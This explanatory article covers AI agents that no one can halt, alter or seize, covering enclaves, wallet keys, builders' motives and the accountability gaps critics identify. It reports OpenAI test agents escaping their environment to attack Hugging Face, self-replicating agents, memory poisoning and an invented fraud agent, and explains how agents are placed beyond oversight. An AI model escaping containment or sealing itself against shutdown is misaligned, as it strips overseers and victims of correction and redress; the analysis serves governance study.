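# AI agents that no one can stop and no one answers for

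## What it means for an AI agent to be beyond anyone's control

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. A language model is software that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. The agent plans, uses a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, reads the result and plans again. Some agents handle money. An agent normally has an operator, someone who can direct it, change it or switch it off while it runs. An irrevocable agent is one that its maker has deliberately set up without an operator, so that no single party, including the maker, can stop it, change it or take its assets.

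Since 2024, developers have built agents that are, or that they say are, beyond anyone's control. On Spore.fun, a platform that opened that year, language-model agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue crypto tokens to pay for their upkeep and set up successor agents, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). Writers call such agents "sovereign", "self-sovereign", "decentralised" or "unstoppable", often without saying which of several properties they mean.

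The number of such agents is unclear. In a count updated to 1 September 2026, *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 979 traded tokens tied to projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, together worth $16.03 billion. It also reports 530,266 entries in ERC-8004, a public directory of agents. Neither number measures how many agents cannot be shut down. A project can issue a token for a trading bot that its owner can switch off at any time, and a directory entry does not show whether anyone can shut the agent down.

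### The parts of an agent that handles money

The deployer is the person or organisation that sets an agent running, whether or not they keep any control afterwards. The host owns or operates the physical machine the agent runs on. Together with a few outside companies, the deployer and host ordinarily control everything an agent consists of.

| Part | What it does | Who ordinarily controls it |
|---|---|---|
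| Language model | Produces the text that becomes the agent's next step | The company that sells access to it |
| Program loop | Sends the situation to the model, carries out the reply, repeats | The deployer |
| Memory | Stores instructions and past events for later steps | The deployer |
| Wallet key | Authorises payments | The deployer, or a company that stores the key for them |
| Account credentials | Log the agent in to social media, email and other services | The deployer, as long as the platform allows the account |
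| Rented machine | Runs the loop and stores the rest | The host |

An ordinary agent can therefore be stopped in several ways. According to *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), the owner pays for every call to the model and can end the agent at any moment, and the model company can halt it by banning the account. The model company loses this power if the deployer uses an open-weight model, one whose published parameters anyone can download and run. The deployer doesn't need to own the hardware. Services such as Venice.ai run open-weight models in exchange for cryptocurrency and don't require an account, so an agent can already buy its own model calls, as *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) observes.

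The deployer still controls the loop, the memory, the key and the passwords. To make an agent irrevocable, the deployer has to put all four somewhere even the deployer can no longer access, and the agent needs money that no bank can cut off. Two technologies make this possible.

### Keys, blockchains and smart contracts

A bank knows who owns each account. It can freeze the account and often reverse a payment, and it will do so when a court orders it. A cryptocurrency account is controlled by whoever knows its private key, a long secret number. Software derives a public key from the private key, and then derives from the public key an address, which works much like an account number. The holder signs each transfer with the private key, and anyone can check the signature against the public key without learning the secret. Marino and Juels (2025) note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency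 and Smart Contracts* that getting an address requires only a key pair. A program that could never pass a bank's identity check can therefore have one. There is no bank to turn to if the private key is stolen or lost. Anyone who copies it can spend the money, and if every copy disappears, the money can never be moved.

The record of who owns what sits on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers each store in full and add to by a fixed procedure for reaching agreement. No administrator holds a master copy, so a court has no administrator to order. Halting or rewriting transfers would require controlling most of the computers in the network, which Marino and Juels call difficult, but they acknowledge that Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has rolled back its ledger at least once.

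A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold its own balance, and it pays out according to its code whenever someone calls it. For instance, a contract can run an entire sale of new tokens, taking in a buyer's currency and sending back tokens. Once a contract is published, even its author cannot edit or withdraw it, unless the author wrote that ability into the code (Hu and Rong, 2026, *Sovereign Agents*).

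Some stablecoins, which are crypto tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar, have issuers who can freeze particular balances. The companies behind USDC and Tether, two of the largest, can do this. Marino and Juels state in one place that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen and in another that stablecoin contracts allow freezing and confiscation. The first statement is true of ether, Ethereum's built-in currency, because it has no issuer who could intervene, but it is not true of these stablecoins, and an agent may well hold both.

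### Enclaves and remote attestation

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that blockchains do not by themselves keep data confidential. Anyone can read a public blockchain, so the agent's private key has to sit on an ordinary computer, where the deployer or the host could normally read it.

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, can keep an agent's private key from the person who deployed the agent. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter, even with full control of the operating system. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with a version of it. The deployer loads the agent's program into the enclave, and the program generates its private key there, so that only the address comes out. The processor also computes a hash of the loaded code, a short fingerprint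 that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs a statement containing the hash, called a quote, in a procedure known as remote attestation. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent, called the relying party, compares the fingerprint in the quote with that of the source code the deployer has published. If they match, and the code contains no line that hands over the key, the relying party can conclude that the deployer does not have it. An enclave can also protect passwords, as in the 2024 experiment tee_hee_he, whose makers sealed a Twitter account's login in one.

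Allen and colleagues describe the assurance an attestation quote gives as a certificate that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. If the program fetches a weather report from a named website, the certificate can show that the report came from there, but not that it is accurate. A fraudulent program can also get a valid quote, just as an honest one can. The quote is only as reliable as the chip maker's certificate for that processor and its firmware.

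Most real agents are only partly sealed. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, judge several of the hardware components mature enough for targeted use but find no widely established framework that combines them into a complete system for working agents. For example, if an agent's loop runs in an enclave but its model runs at an outside company, that company receives every prompt and produces every reply.

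An enclave does not guarantee that its program will keep running. Allen and colleagues sort such systems by confidentiality (outsiders cannot look in), integrity (outsiders cannot tamper) and availability (the program keeps running), and enclaves are built for the first two. A host who cannot read anything inside an enclave can still turn off the machine. Blockchains are good at availability, and Bitcoin has gone more than a decade without a major outage.

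### Acting alone and being impossible to stop

Autonomy and unstoppability are separate properties of an AI agent, though people often call an agent autonomous when they mean that nobody can stop it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* traces autonomy to the AI and unstoppability to computing power that anyone can use without permission.

An agent system can have a great deal of autonomy and still be within human reach, as a recent incident shows. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. Their weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a commentary on the incident, classes the agents as rogue but not sovereign because somebody could still have walked up to the right machine and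 cut its power. Conversely, a smart contract that follows a handful of fixed rules and includes no AI has almost no autonomy, but its author may be unable to stop it.

Hu and Rong call this condition agentic sovereignty, which they define as an agent's capacity to persist, act and control resources while the infrastructure it runs on keeps others from overriding it. By "sovereignty" they mean only "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence", and they don't suggest that the agent has a right to rule anything or to be left alone. Override power here is the ability to stop or change a system without the consent of the system or anyone else. On this account, sovereignty depends on an agent's situation rather than its intelligence, so an agent running in an enclave on a decentralised network would lose it if the same code were moved to an ordinary cloud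 server.

Being beyond control also comes in degrees. Hu and Rong use "infrastructural hardness" to mean how far the systems beneath an agent resist intervention or collapse. They describe six layers: cables and data centres, the internet's routing protocols, the blockchain, the networks that pay independent owners to lend out their hardware, the enclave, and the agent itself. Hardness is greater when more machines in more places do the computing, when only the agent holds its keys, when no one can edit the code after release, when the rules can change only by broad agreement, and when the agent has enough money to survive losing any one supplier.

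The paper's own cases show the limits of a single scale. It places Spore.fun near the top, largely because the developers can neither end the agents nor read their keys, but the definition covers every party, not only developers. It places Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous in 2024 for promoting a crypto token, lower because X could have suspended the account on which it depended. According to the paper, an agent inherits protection from each layer and stays vulnerable to failure at any of them. If so, layers of protection do not simply add up, and one weak layer may matter more than five strong ones. Knowing which layer is weak, and who could act on it, is more useful than knowing an agent's overall place on the scale.

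Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, offer a competing definition: a self-sovereign agent is an AI system that sustains its own operation without continuing human involvement. They set out four levels leading to it. At level 1 a human sponsor pays, and ending the agent is trivial. At level 2 the agent's expected income covers its spending on model calls, tools, hosting, fees and failed attempts. At level 3 it can start new copies of itself on other machines faster than anyone takes the old ones down. At level 4 it can also rewrite its own strategy and code as conditions change. An agent could meet this definition without an enclave, and without its maker having planned for it to outlast their control. Conversely, an irrevocable agent may earn nothing and stop when its prepaid hosting runs out. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues saw only limited evidence that agents could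 support themselves for long, but argued that the ingredients already existed.

### Four powers that people run together

People can lose four different powers over an AI agent: to halt it, to alter it, to seize its assets, and to make someone answer for what it did. Any one of these can remain when the others are gone, but most people who worry about such agents treat several of the losses as one. Marino and Juels, for example, imagine an agent that someone has told to increase its holdings and that launches a pyramid scheme by smart contract. They write that there might be no way to take down either the contract or the agent, and no clear recourse through confiscating funds or prosecuting anyone.

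The power to halt an agent is separate from the power to seize its money. At level 2 on the scale of Qu and colleagues, shutting down one machine can disable an agent, whatever its wallet contains. But if the only copy of the private key was in that machine's enclave, the coins remain visible on the blockchain and nobody can move them, including the agent's victims. A stablecoin issuer can freeze the agent's balance in a moment, but the agent keeps posting, trading its other assets and talking to customers.

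Altering an agent means changing its code, instructions or memory. A deployer who seals the program and leaves no route for updates can no longer do this, even to repair a fault that turns up the next day. Outsiders may still be able to alter the agent in some ways. Hu and colleagues list ways of planting false entries in an agent's memory, which changes its behaviour without touching the sealed code. Freysa, an agent guarding a pool of prize money, made a game of such outside influence, in which humans could change its decisions about the money only by persuading it.

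Holding someone accountable for an agent's acts requires finding an accountable principal, an identified person or company that the law holds responsible for them. Technical control is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A named deployer who has destroyed every key can still be summoned to court, while a host able to cut the power may not know what it is hosting. Hu and Rong argue that responsibility becomes more diffuse at each layer of the stack. But irrevocability, as defined above, concerns only halting, altering and seizing, so an irrevocable agent can still have a well-known company behind it. The hardest case is an ownerless agent, one whose owner has died, has disappeared, cannot be identified or never existed.

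### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous deployer rents an enclave machine and loads an agent into it. The agent's program generates its own wallet key inside the enclave and changes the password on its social media account, so the deployer can't access either. The agent uses a language model through a commercial subscription. It then advertises a new token on social media with false claims about a business behind it, and 500 people pay $1,200 each, or $600,000 in total, for tokens that turn out to be worthless. When they find out, the agent's wallet holds $400,000 in a dollar stablecoin and $100,000 in ether.

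Outsiders don't know whether the deployer planned the fraud or merely told the agent to make money. Taking everything in the wallet would not fully repay the 500 buyers. Shared equally, the $500,000 would give each of them $1,000, and the stablecoin alone would give them $800. If the sale runs through a smart contract, the contract would keep taking money from new buyers even after the agent was halted, unless someone had written in a way to shut it down.

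## The case for agents that no one can override

The buyers in the invented fraud are stuck because nobody can take money out of the agent's wallet, but people who build irrevocable agents worry about wallets that somebody can empty. The deployer of an ordinary agent has a copy of its wallet key, so anyone who sends the agent money is trusting the deployer, even if the agent is advertised as autonomous. If the 500 buyers had paid their $600,000 to an honest but ordinary trading agent, its deployer could still have moved all of it to a private address.

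*The Future of Crypto x AI*, an essay from Oasis, which develops blockchain and enclave software, says that one person or a small group controls most agents' treasuries, which makes scams easier. *Smart Agents*, Ritual Foundation's pitch for a rival product, reports that humans frequently controlled agents' wallets and that most agents ran outside enclaves, with their private keys exposed to developers. Neither organisation gives a count, and both sell a remedy. But the problem would exist even if few deployers stole, because an outsider can't tell an honest deployer from one who is waiting for the balance to grow before taking it.

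Outsiders also can't always tell whether an agent writes its own posts. A person may be pretending to be the machine, which Nous Research, a group that develops AI models, calls the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. Its example is Truth Terminal, whose operator copied the chatbot's replies and posted them by hand. The operator may have copied them faithfully, but nobody outside could check. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, describe Truth Terminal as managing its Twitter account and wallet independently, and write that supporters trust such agents because they have no human operator to manipulate them.

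A deployer has to show that they no longer know the password in use. Promising to forget it isn't enough, because nobody can verify that a person has forgotten something.

### The tee_hee_he experiment

On 29 October 2024, members of Nous Research and of Teleport, a team at the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots, launched a chatbot called tee_hee_he. It had an Ethereum address and a Twitter account, where it posted every half hour. Its makers wanted the program to own both in a practical sense, meaning that only the program could use them.

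The program could generate its own Ethereum key inside an enclave, but gaining exclusive control of the Twitter account was harder. The makers knew the original password, and platforms normally offer several other ways to recover an account. The program therefore had to set a new password that only it knew and disable the other recovery methods.

The enclave issued its quote only after this handover, and the quote included the account's name. Anyone relying on the quote could conclude that a genuine Intel chip was running the published program and that the program had already taken over that account. A quote issued before the handover would have shown which program was running, but not that the makers had lost access.

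In principle anyone could do this check, but it took some skill, and at first it wasn't possible. *truth of AI Agent*, by Phala, the company whose software ran the enclave, dates the announcement to 4:11 p.m. Pacific time and the release of the code to 7:19, so for three hours outsiders had nothing to compare the quote with. They also couldn't yet rebuild the underlying system image exactly from its source, so they had to inspect the released copy for back doors. One configuration file contained secret access keys that the makers couldn't publish, so Phala used a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that the file named the right program without revealing the rest of it. Few of the account's followers could have worked through all this, so most had to rely on specialists. That is still better than relying on the deployer alone, because any specialist can expose a false claim.

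A token called TEE appeared 34 minutes after the announcement, and its total paper value reached $45 million. Phala writes that the attestation data make it easy to verify that the agent and the token are not linked. Someone who reads the code can confirm that the agent doesn't issue or control the token. But the attestation data don't cover the makers' private dealings, so people had to take the makers' word that they had no connection with any token.

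The agent's memory, program loop and credentials sat inside the enclave, but its language model did not. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them to outside model companies, and Nous Research acknowledges that it relied on OpenRouter to carry them out faithfully. Outsiders had evidence that the makers weren't typing posts into the account, but no evidence of which model wrote the posts or whether anyone changed the text on the way. Twitter could still delete a post or suspend the account.

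The makers also limited how much control they gave up. Seven days after launch, the program would reveal the account credentials to them, so that they could recover the account or pass it to another AI. They describe no such release for the Ethereum key. For that week they could not alter the agent or take its account, but they could still halt it, since they could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran it. Oasis' *The Agentic Web* calls tee_hee_he the first provably autonomous agent in an enclave, yet it was not irrevocable as defined above. The off switch did little harm to the demonstration, because cutting the power would have silenced the account without producing a post that could be mistaken for the agent's.

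### What builders told interviewers

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people experienced in deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also transcribed ten public recordings, eight from a 2025 Ethereum summit on agents and two that interviewees recommended. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes and the others reviewed the work. The researchers found interviewees by email and through referrals from other interviewees, and they acknowledge that this may favour people of similar background. The interviewees were mainly developers and founders, so the study is better evidence of why people build these agents than of what users want from them.

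Trust was the main motive. One developer thought machines were more honest than people: "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do." This is the weakest of the reasons, and Hu and colleagues themselves list deception among language models' known failings. A developer at a blockchain risk organisation said instead that people trust agents that hold their own keys because no human can dump the tokens (sell a large holding at once and leave everyone else with the loss). Another developer asked how depositors could otherwise know that nobody had built a back door into an agent. Some interviewees distrusted any system that concentrates power in one party.

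The creator of a social app gave two other reasons for such agents. An agent's votes and payments are visible on the blockchain, so everyone can compare them with what a proposal told it to do, and the agent keeps carrying out a policy as people come and go. Neither benefit requires an agent that no one can override. A public ledger would show the same payments even if someone could switch the agent off.

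Interviewees disagreed about what counts as decentralised. Several described an entity that runs without human intervention after launch and that nobody can easily edit. A manager at a crypto finance firm objected that the models, the logic connecting them and the platforms where agents interact all sit outside the blockchain. One developer had built an agent inside an enclave and had no access to its email or Twitter account. He called self-sovereignty the next level after autonomy, but his company let customers assign control of an agent's updates to the holder of a single key, a group that signs jointly, or an organisation that votes. A customer who chooses the single key can rewrite the agent at will, even though the word "self-sovereign" suggests the customer has given up that power.

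Builders met many problems they had not fully anticipated. The social app's agents published material that broke community norms and that nobody could delete. On Spore.fun, attackers flooded an agent's Twitter feed with claims about a token until the agent believed it owned the token. An enclave does not prevent this, because the false claims arrive as ordinary input. The developer who praised agents with their own keys also compared the risk to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database".

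Their remedies varied:

- Spore.fun's builders added an automatic kill switch, which stops an agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. This removes agents that investors have abandoned, but an agent making money from a fraud would pass the test.
- Some proposed human "counsellors" who could veto risky actions, or a group that could jointly freeze an agent.
- Three interviewees said people could disable agents by withdrawing the services they use. One of them, a game developer, thought most current agents would collapse without data feeds or model access, though stopping one that ran wholly on a blockchain would mean pausing the entire network.

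Hu and colleagues argue that an agent without a kill switch leaves people dependent on an unreliable model, while a kill switch defeats the purpose by restoring human control. But a kill switch defeats the purpose only if it also lets its holder rewrite the agent or take its money. For a week, the makers of tee_hee_he could shut it down but could not do either of those things.

### Agents that pay their own way

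Some builders want more than protection from a dishonest deployer. In *The Future of Crypto x AI*, Oasis argues that an agent needs "economic agency", meaning it controls its own money and can prove that no human does. Its developers can then make it pay for its own model calls, so that "each agent must now earn to survive". Oasis presents this as both a safeguard for users and an evolutionary pressure that could improve agents' behaviour. Sigil Wen's Automaton project is based on a similar idea, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has criticised.

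An agent under this pressure keeps running if it brings in money, whether through useful work or deceit, so its survival does not show that it is useful. If the agent in the invented fraud spent $50 a day on hosting and model calls, the $500,000 left in its wallet would last about 27 years. Oasis acknowledges that language models are far more open to attack than smart contracts. It therefore requires more than an enclave before trusting an agent, including open code, an audit and a key service that no single party runs.

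Allen and colleagues doubt that a wallet does as much as its promoters claim. In their terms, it gives an agent neither intelligence autonomy, roughly the ability to decide for itself, nor execution autonomy, the freedom from being shut down. Programs could already make payments through ordinary financial companies. Allen and colleagues find it more defensible to claim that blockchain payment systems are themselves harder to interfere with than centralised ones. That advantage is open to people as well as AI agents.

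Ritual, a company that builds a blockchain for agents, gives the most ambitious account of what full independence would take in its essay *Artificial Intelligence*. The essay defines autonomy by seven properties, and an agent that lacks any of them is "not autonomous yet". Ritual's *TEEs* explains what each property requires beyond an enclave.

| Property | What Ritual means by it | What it requires besides an enclave |
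|---|---|---|
| Immortality | The agent survives crashes because its life is tied to a network, not to one server | Restarts that the network manages, preserved memory |
| Emancipation | No outsider can force it to act or seize its keys alone | Rules on which programs may act, safeguards against compromise |
| Teleportability | Its identity and memory move intact to another machine | Stored state, a recoverable identity |
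| Financial sovereignty | It holds assets and signs its own payments | Wallet software, spending rules that outsiders can audit |
| Privacy | Its internal state stays hidden by default | Policies for keys, a way to revoke access |
| Internet-native interoperability | It uses ordinary websites and services directly | Access controls, connections to those services |
| Computational sovereignty | It has lasting access to a model that no company can withdraw | Affordable open-weight models, durable hosting |

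Ritual argues that every capability an agent does not securely hold for itself brings back a human operator, a platform or an assumption of trust. A company that sells access to a closed model can cut off a customer, tighten its rules, raise its prices or change the model's behaviour without notice. Ritual accepts that this may suit many software products but considers it a poor basis for agents meant to last. It doesn't expect the leading AI companies to build the alternative because, according to its *Vision*, they have publicly promised guardrails and kill switches and earn more by keeping humans in the loop.

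Ritual and the makers of tee_hee_he disagree about how much privacy an agent needs. Nous Research, one of those makers, holds that an agent's memory, program and model can all be public if nobody can tamper with them, and that only its credentials must be secret. Ritual holds that if others can see an agent's thinking, they can predict and therefore control it. Outsiders who want to check whether a human is secretly running the agent can inspect more of it under Nous Research's approach.

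Ritual's claims about permanence also differ in strength. Ritual Foundation promises that an agent with funds "operates forever". On its current site, Ritual makes a more limited claim. The agent chooses among many unconnected companies that rent out enclave machines, and it pays its own bill. If it loses one host, it can move to a competitor. Ritual therefore says that "no single company can switch it off", though an agent that runs out of money still stops.

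Even if an agent is irrevocable in the sense that no single party can override it, the network as a whole may still be able to. In Ritual's design, a shared registry records which programs are valid, and only approved programs can reach the secrets assigned to them. Ritual wants this because attackers have broken enclaves before, and it writes that a system nobody can retire is not secure. If the network withdrew its approval, an agent running the rejected program would presumably lose its keys.

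### Whom the agent has to lock out

The builders' case combines four aims, and they call for different people to lose different powers.

| Aim | What the deployer must be unable to do | What others must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that no human is interfering | Alter the agent or use its accounts unnoticed | The same, for the host and the model service |
| Protection from theft by insiders | Take the money or rewrite the code that guards it | The same, for the host or any other insider acting alone |
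| Persistence | Nothing | End the agent by withdrawing one service |
| Resistance to censorship | Halt, alter or seize, even under pressure | Halt, alter or seize |

To prove that no human is interfering with an agent, the deployer has to make interference visible, which is easier than making it impossible. Nous Research mentions that an agent could sign each message with its private key, so that its audience would ignore unsigned messages, even from someone with the account's password. A public record of every change to the program would let the deployer repair faults openly. An off switch is also compatible with proving that no one is interfering, as long as the record includes restarts. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a deployer who can restart an agent from a saved state could keep doing so until it gave a convenient reply.

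Protecting depositors from theft by the deployer requires more than making theft visible. The deployer must have neither the key nor the ability to change the code that controls it, though several people who can act only jointly might safely have both. The deployer may keep the off switch. If the only key is in that machine, switching it off could strand the depositors' money, which would be a serious loss and a possible means of extortion, but it would not give the deployer the money. Outsiders' powers matter less here. The issuer of the stablecoin in the invented wallet could freeze $400,000 of the $500,000 without making it any easier for the deployer to steal. A court that can order repayment protects depositors whom the deployer has cheated.

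An agent can outlast its deployer without locking the deployer out. It needs money, spare machines and an arrangement for restarting it. The deployer can keep full control until death and then pass that control to a successor, as company founders do. The agent also has to avoid depending on any one supplier, but an operator can arrange alternatives for an ordinary agent that people can override, too.

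Censorship is different because the pressure may come from anyone, including a platform, a hosting company or a government. If the agent is to keep publishing something a government has banned, the deployer can't keep a key either, since officials could arrest the deployer and demand it. Having no key therefore protects both the agent and the deployer. This is the one aim that calls for an agent that no one, including its deployer, can stop, and it has real force where the authority giving the order is abusive.

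The evidence that builders need censorship resistance is thinner. Hu and colleagues list it among the forces behind these agents, but their interviewees gave trust as their main motive, and the reasons the paper sets out for that concern keys, hardware and concentrated power. Ritual's examples against closed models are commercial, such as a price rise or a cancelled account, and an operator could escape these by moving to an open-weight model. A deployer also cannot seal an agent against censors alone. In the invented fraud, an agent that a government could not silence would also be beyond the reach of a court that wanted to give the 500 buyers their money back.

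## The case that such agents leave harm with no one to answer for it

To get the 500 buyers their money back, a court needs someone it can order to repay them. Critics of irrevocable agents argue that there may be no such person. The companies that supply the agent with connections, computing power and hardware can each deny responsibility for the fraud, the agent can't stand trial, and the deployer can no longer comply. Hu and Rong make the most detailed version of this argument in *Sovereign Agents*. They go through six layers, from cables up to the agent itself, and ask who could answer for the agent's conduct at each one.

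### Why each supplier can disclaim the agent

Cable companies carry data whatever it contains. Hu and Rong compare them with highway authorities, which don't answer for where drivers go. Encryption and the volume of traffic make inspection impractical, and the law often protects common carriers, companies that carry traffic for the public. Internet providers, in the next layer, route data by its address. They may have to help the police with a lawful wiretap, but they can't judge the purpose of encrypted messages.

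Blockchains depend on validators, people and companies whose computers check transactions and add them to the ledger without asking what they are for. Hu and Rong overstate the constraint on validators, at least for Ethereum, when they write that one who refused particular transactions would break the network's rules and lose money. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, a news report from February 2026, describes a proposed change called FOCIL, which would stop validators from holding up a transaction by refusing to process it. Ethereum wouldn't need this change if validators already had to accept every transaction.

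The next layer is a network of independent owners who rent out their machines. An owner whose machine runs an enclave can't see what the program inside is doing, and Hu and Rong ask how anyone could be accountable for behaviour they can't observe. Even the chip maker can't reach into the enclave remotely, because it built the enclave that way. At the top is the agent, which no court can fine or imprison. Attackers can plant false memories in the agent, so even a decision it made alone may be partly someone else's doing.

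Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" on the way up. They compare this with the political theorist Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands", in which many people in an organisation contribute to an outcome and none individually meets the conditions for blame. But an investigator can follow an organisation's chain of command, while the suppliers of an irrevocable agent may never have heard of one another.

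These are good reasons not to police every customer in advance, but they are weaker once a supplier knows about a fraud. If one of the buyers shows the host that its machine is running the agent, the host can no longer claim it didn't know, and it can turn the machine off without seeing inside the enclave.

The six layers also leave out the deployer. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026), a later paper, uses a different set of layers, two of which, identity and ownership, cover the deployer. Identity ranges from a named customer, through a wallet address that investigators might trace, to nobody traceable. Ownership ranges from one person with full control, through a group that decides jointly, to an agent that nobody can override. An agent can be at opposite ends of the two scales, as when an anonymous person runs one from a laptop and switches it off every night.

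### The four invalidities

Hu and Rong also list four "invalidities", reasons why existing law falls short, which they credit to an earlier paper with Janna Tay:

- **Jurisdiction:** The agent operates on networks that cross borders, so no single country's law fully applies.
- **Technical control:** The system's design resists control from outside.
- **Enforcement:** Regulators may identify and punish the person who launched a rogue agent and still be unable to stop it.
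- **Accountability:** An agent is not a legal person, so it can't bear rights or duties.

In *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?*, a summary of the earlier work, Hu (2025) calls such systems "unstoppable in the wild" and compares their resilience to that of a spreading virus.

The jurisdiction problem is real, but it isn't unique to irrevocable agents. Activity can move to a more permissive country, as Bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021. Still, the deployer, the host and the 500 buyers are each located in some country, and a court with jurisdiction over the deployer doesn't need authority over the whole network.

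Accountability invalidity applies to all software, because no program is a legal person. Qu and colleagues note that the law ordinarily assigns responsibility to the developer, deployer or operator. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The claim didn't depend on treating the chatbot as a person. An agent's lack of personhood leaves no one to answer for harm only if the people behind it can't be held responsible either.

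The critics' case rests mainly on the other two invalidities, because they describe what irrevocability changes. An ordinary deployer who loses in court can shut the agent down, but the deployer of an irrevocable agent can't, even if they want to.

### Whether giving up control also gives up responsibility

In their later paper, Hu and Rong separate two problems. In an accountability gap, nobody can identify a person to hold responsible. In an incapacitation gap, someone can be identified, but acting against that person doesn't change the running system. Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. A Dutch court convicted one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, of laundering money and gave him a prison term of over five years, but the contracts kept running.

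Hu and Rong argue that either gap defeats any governance that relies on telling someone a rule and expecting them to follow it. They add that retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation, the four traditional aims of criminal punishment, all fail. The Tornado Cash case supports only part of this. Imprisoning Pertsev did not stop the contracts, but the court did find a person to blame. Deterrence is also aimed at other developers considering publishing such a system, and its effect on them is hard to judge from whether old contracts are still running.

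Someone can be accountable for an agent even if no one can stop it. The deployer had full control until they chose to give it up. A person who lets a dangerous animal loose can't call it back, but we would still ask why they let it loose.

The strongest objection concerns foresight. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", because nobody intended, foresaw or controlled what they did. The deployer in the invented fraud may have told the agent only to make money, without foreseeing that it would lie about a business. But they could have foreseen that an agent selling things to strangers might do something wrong and that nobody would be able to correct it. That makes them answerable for sealing the agent, even if it does not make them guilty of fraud.

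Another objection is that this treats the deployer as a scapegoat. Hu and Rong cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Elish's concern applies well to an employee whose company gives them a machine to supervise, but less well to a deployer who chose to have no control.

Another reason not to excuse a deployer who loses control is that anyone planning a risky business could then escape responsibility by destroying a key. Qu and colleagues similarly worry that treating agents as legal persons could shield the people behind them, and would keep some liability for those who materially enable or benefit from an agent, especially if it lacks required safeguards.

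The link between deployer and harm weakens over time. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that changes its strategy and produces successors may become very different from what its deployer designed. A fraud in the first week is easier to trace to the launch than one committed ten years later by a successor of a successor. The threat of liability also does little to deter deployers who are anonymous, malicious or ideologically committed.

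The critics' argument is therefore strongest when an agent, like the one in the invented fraud, is both irrevocable, so that nobody can obey an order to stop it, and anonymous, so that nobody receives the order.

Hu and Rong still see a way to govern such agents, which is to build rules into the infrastructure itself. An agent without a verified identity, for instance, could not obtain computing power. Governments could still direct rules at the people who build that infrastructure, including chip makers and blockchain maintainers, who are fewer than the deployers. *Sovereign Agents* sets out the excuses of some of these same suppliers. Hu and Rong acknowledge that their proposal would give these suppliers a great deal of power, with little democratic control over how they use it.

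### What a response to misuse needs

Punishing someone is only part of dealing with harm. Someone also has to notice the fraud, find out who is behind it, contact them, stop further losses, save the evidence, fix the fault and repay the victims. The table compares an irrevocable agent whose deployer is known with one whose deployer nobody can identify.

| Step | Known deployer who has given up control | Unidentifiable deployer |
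|---|---|---|
| Detect | Victims notice, and payments are visible on the blockchain | The same |
| Identify | Possible | Investigators can find the agent's address but not the person |
| Contact | The deployer can explain how the agent works | Nobody has to reply |
| Contain | The deployer can't help, so it depends on outside companies | The same |
| Preserve evidence | The deployer has design records, but the agent's memory stays sealed | Only the blockchain and suppliers' records remain |
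| Repair | The deployer can warn the public but can't change the agent | Nobody can change the agent or explain the fault |
| Compensate | The deployer can pay from their own money | Victims depend on someone being able to take the agent's assets |

In both cases, containment and repair by the deployer fail, but compensation may still be possible. If the deployer of the fraudulent agent were known and had $600,000, a court could order them to repay every buyer in full while the agent kept running. But the agent might defraud another 500 people in the meantime, which would add to what the deployer owed.

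The steps can also conflict. If the host cuts the power to contain the agent, it may destroy the evidence in the agent's memory and leave the buyers' money out of reach. An operator could copy the records and move the money first.

Hu and Rong argue that the usual safeguards against misuse fail too. A person can't approve an agent's decisions if it isn't designed to wait for approval. Regulators can't require an assessment before launch if anyone can rent a machine without permission. Auditors can't inspect a running enclave. The last point needs qualifying, because auditors can read the code before the deployer seals it, and remote attestation can then show that the same code is running. But they can't see what the agent has since stored in its memory, which may matter more if it learns from what people tell it.

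The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing shows the difference an operator makes. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack and moved to contain them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, also published an independent investigation in August.

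OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public. But OpenAI could then act on the agents directly, and METR could investigate their behaviour because records existed and someone could share them. If an anonymous deployer had sealed the same agents in enclaves, Hugging Face could still have repaired its own systems, but it would have had no one to ask for an explanation and no one who could promise that the attack wouldn't resume.

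### Buterin's objection to Automaton

In February 2026, Sigil Wen announced Automaton, an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself without a human. He presented it as a step towards "Web 4.0". According to Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, the agent regularly checks its wallet, spends less when its balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It buys servers and model calls through a marketplace called Conway Cloud, which takes stablecoins and doesn't require an account.

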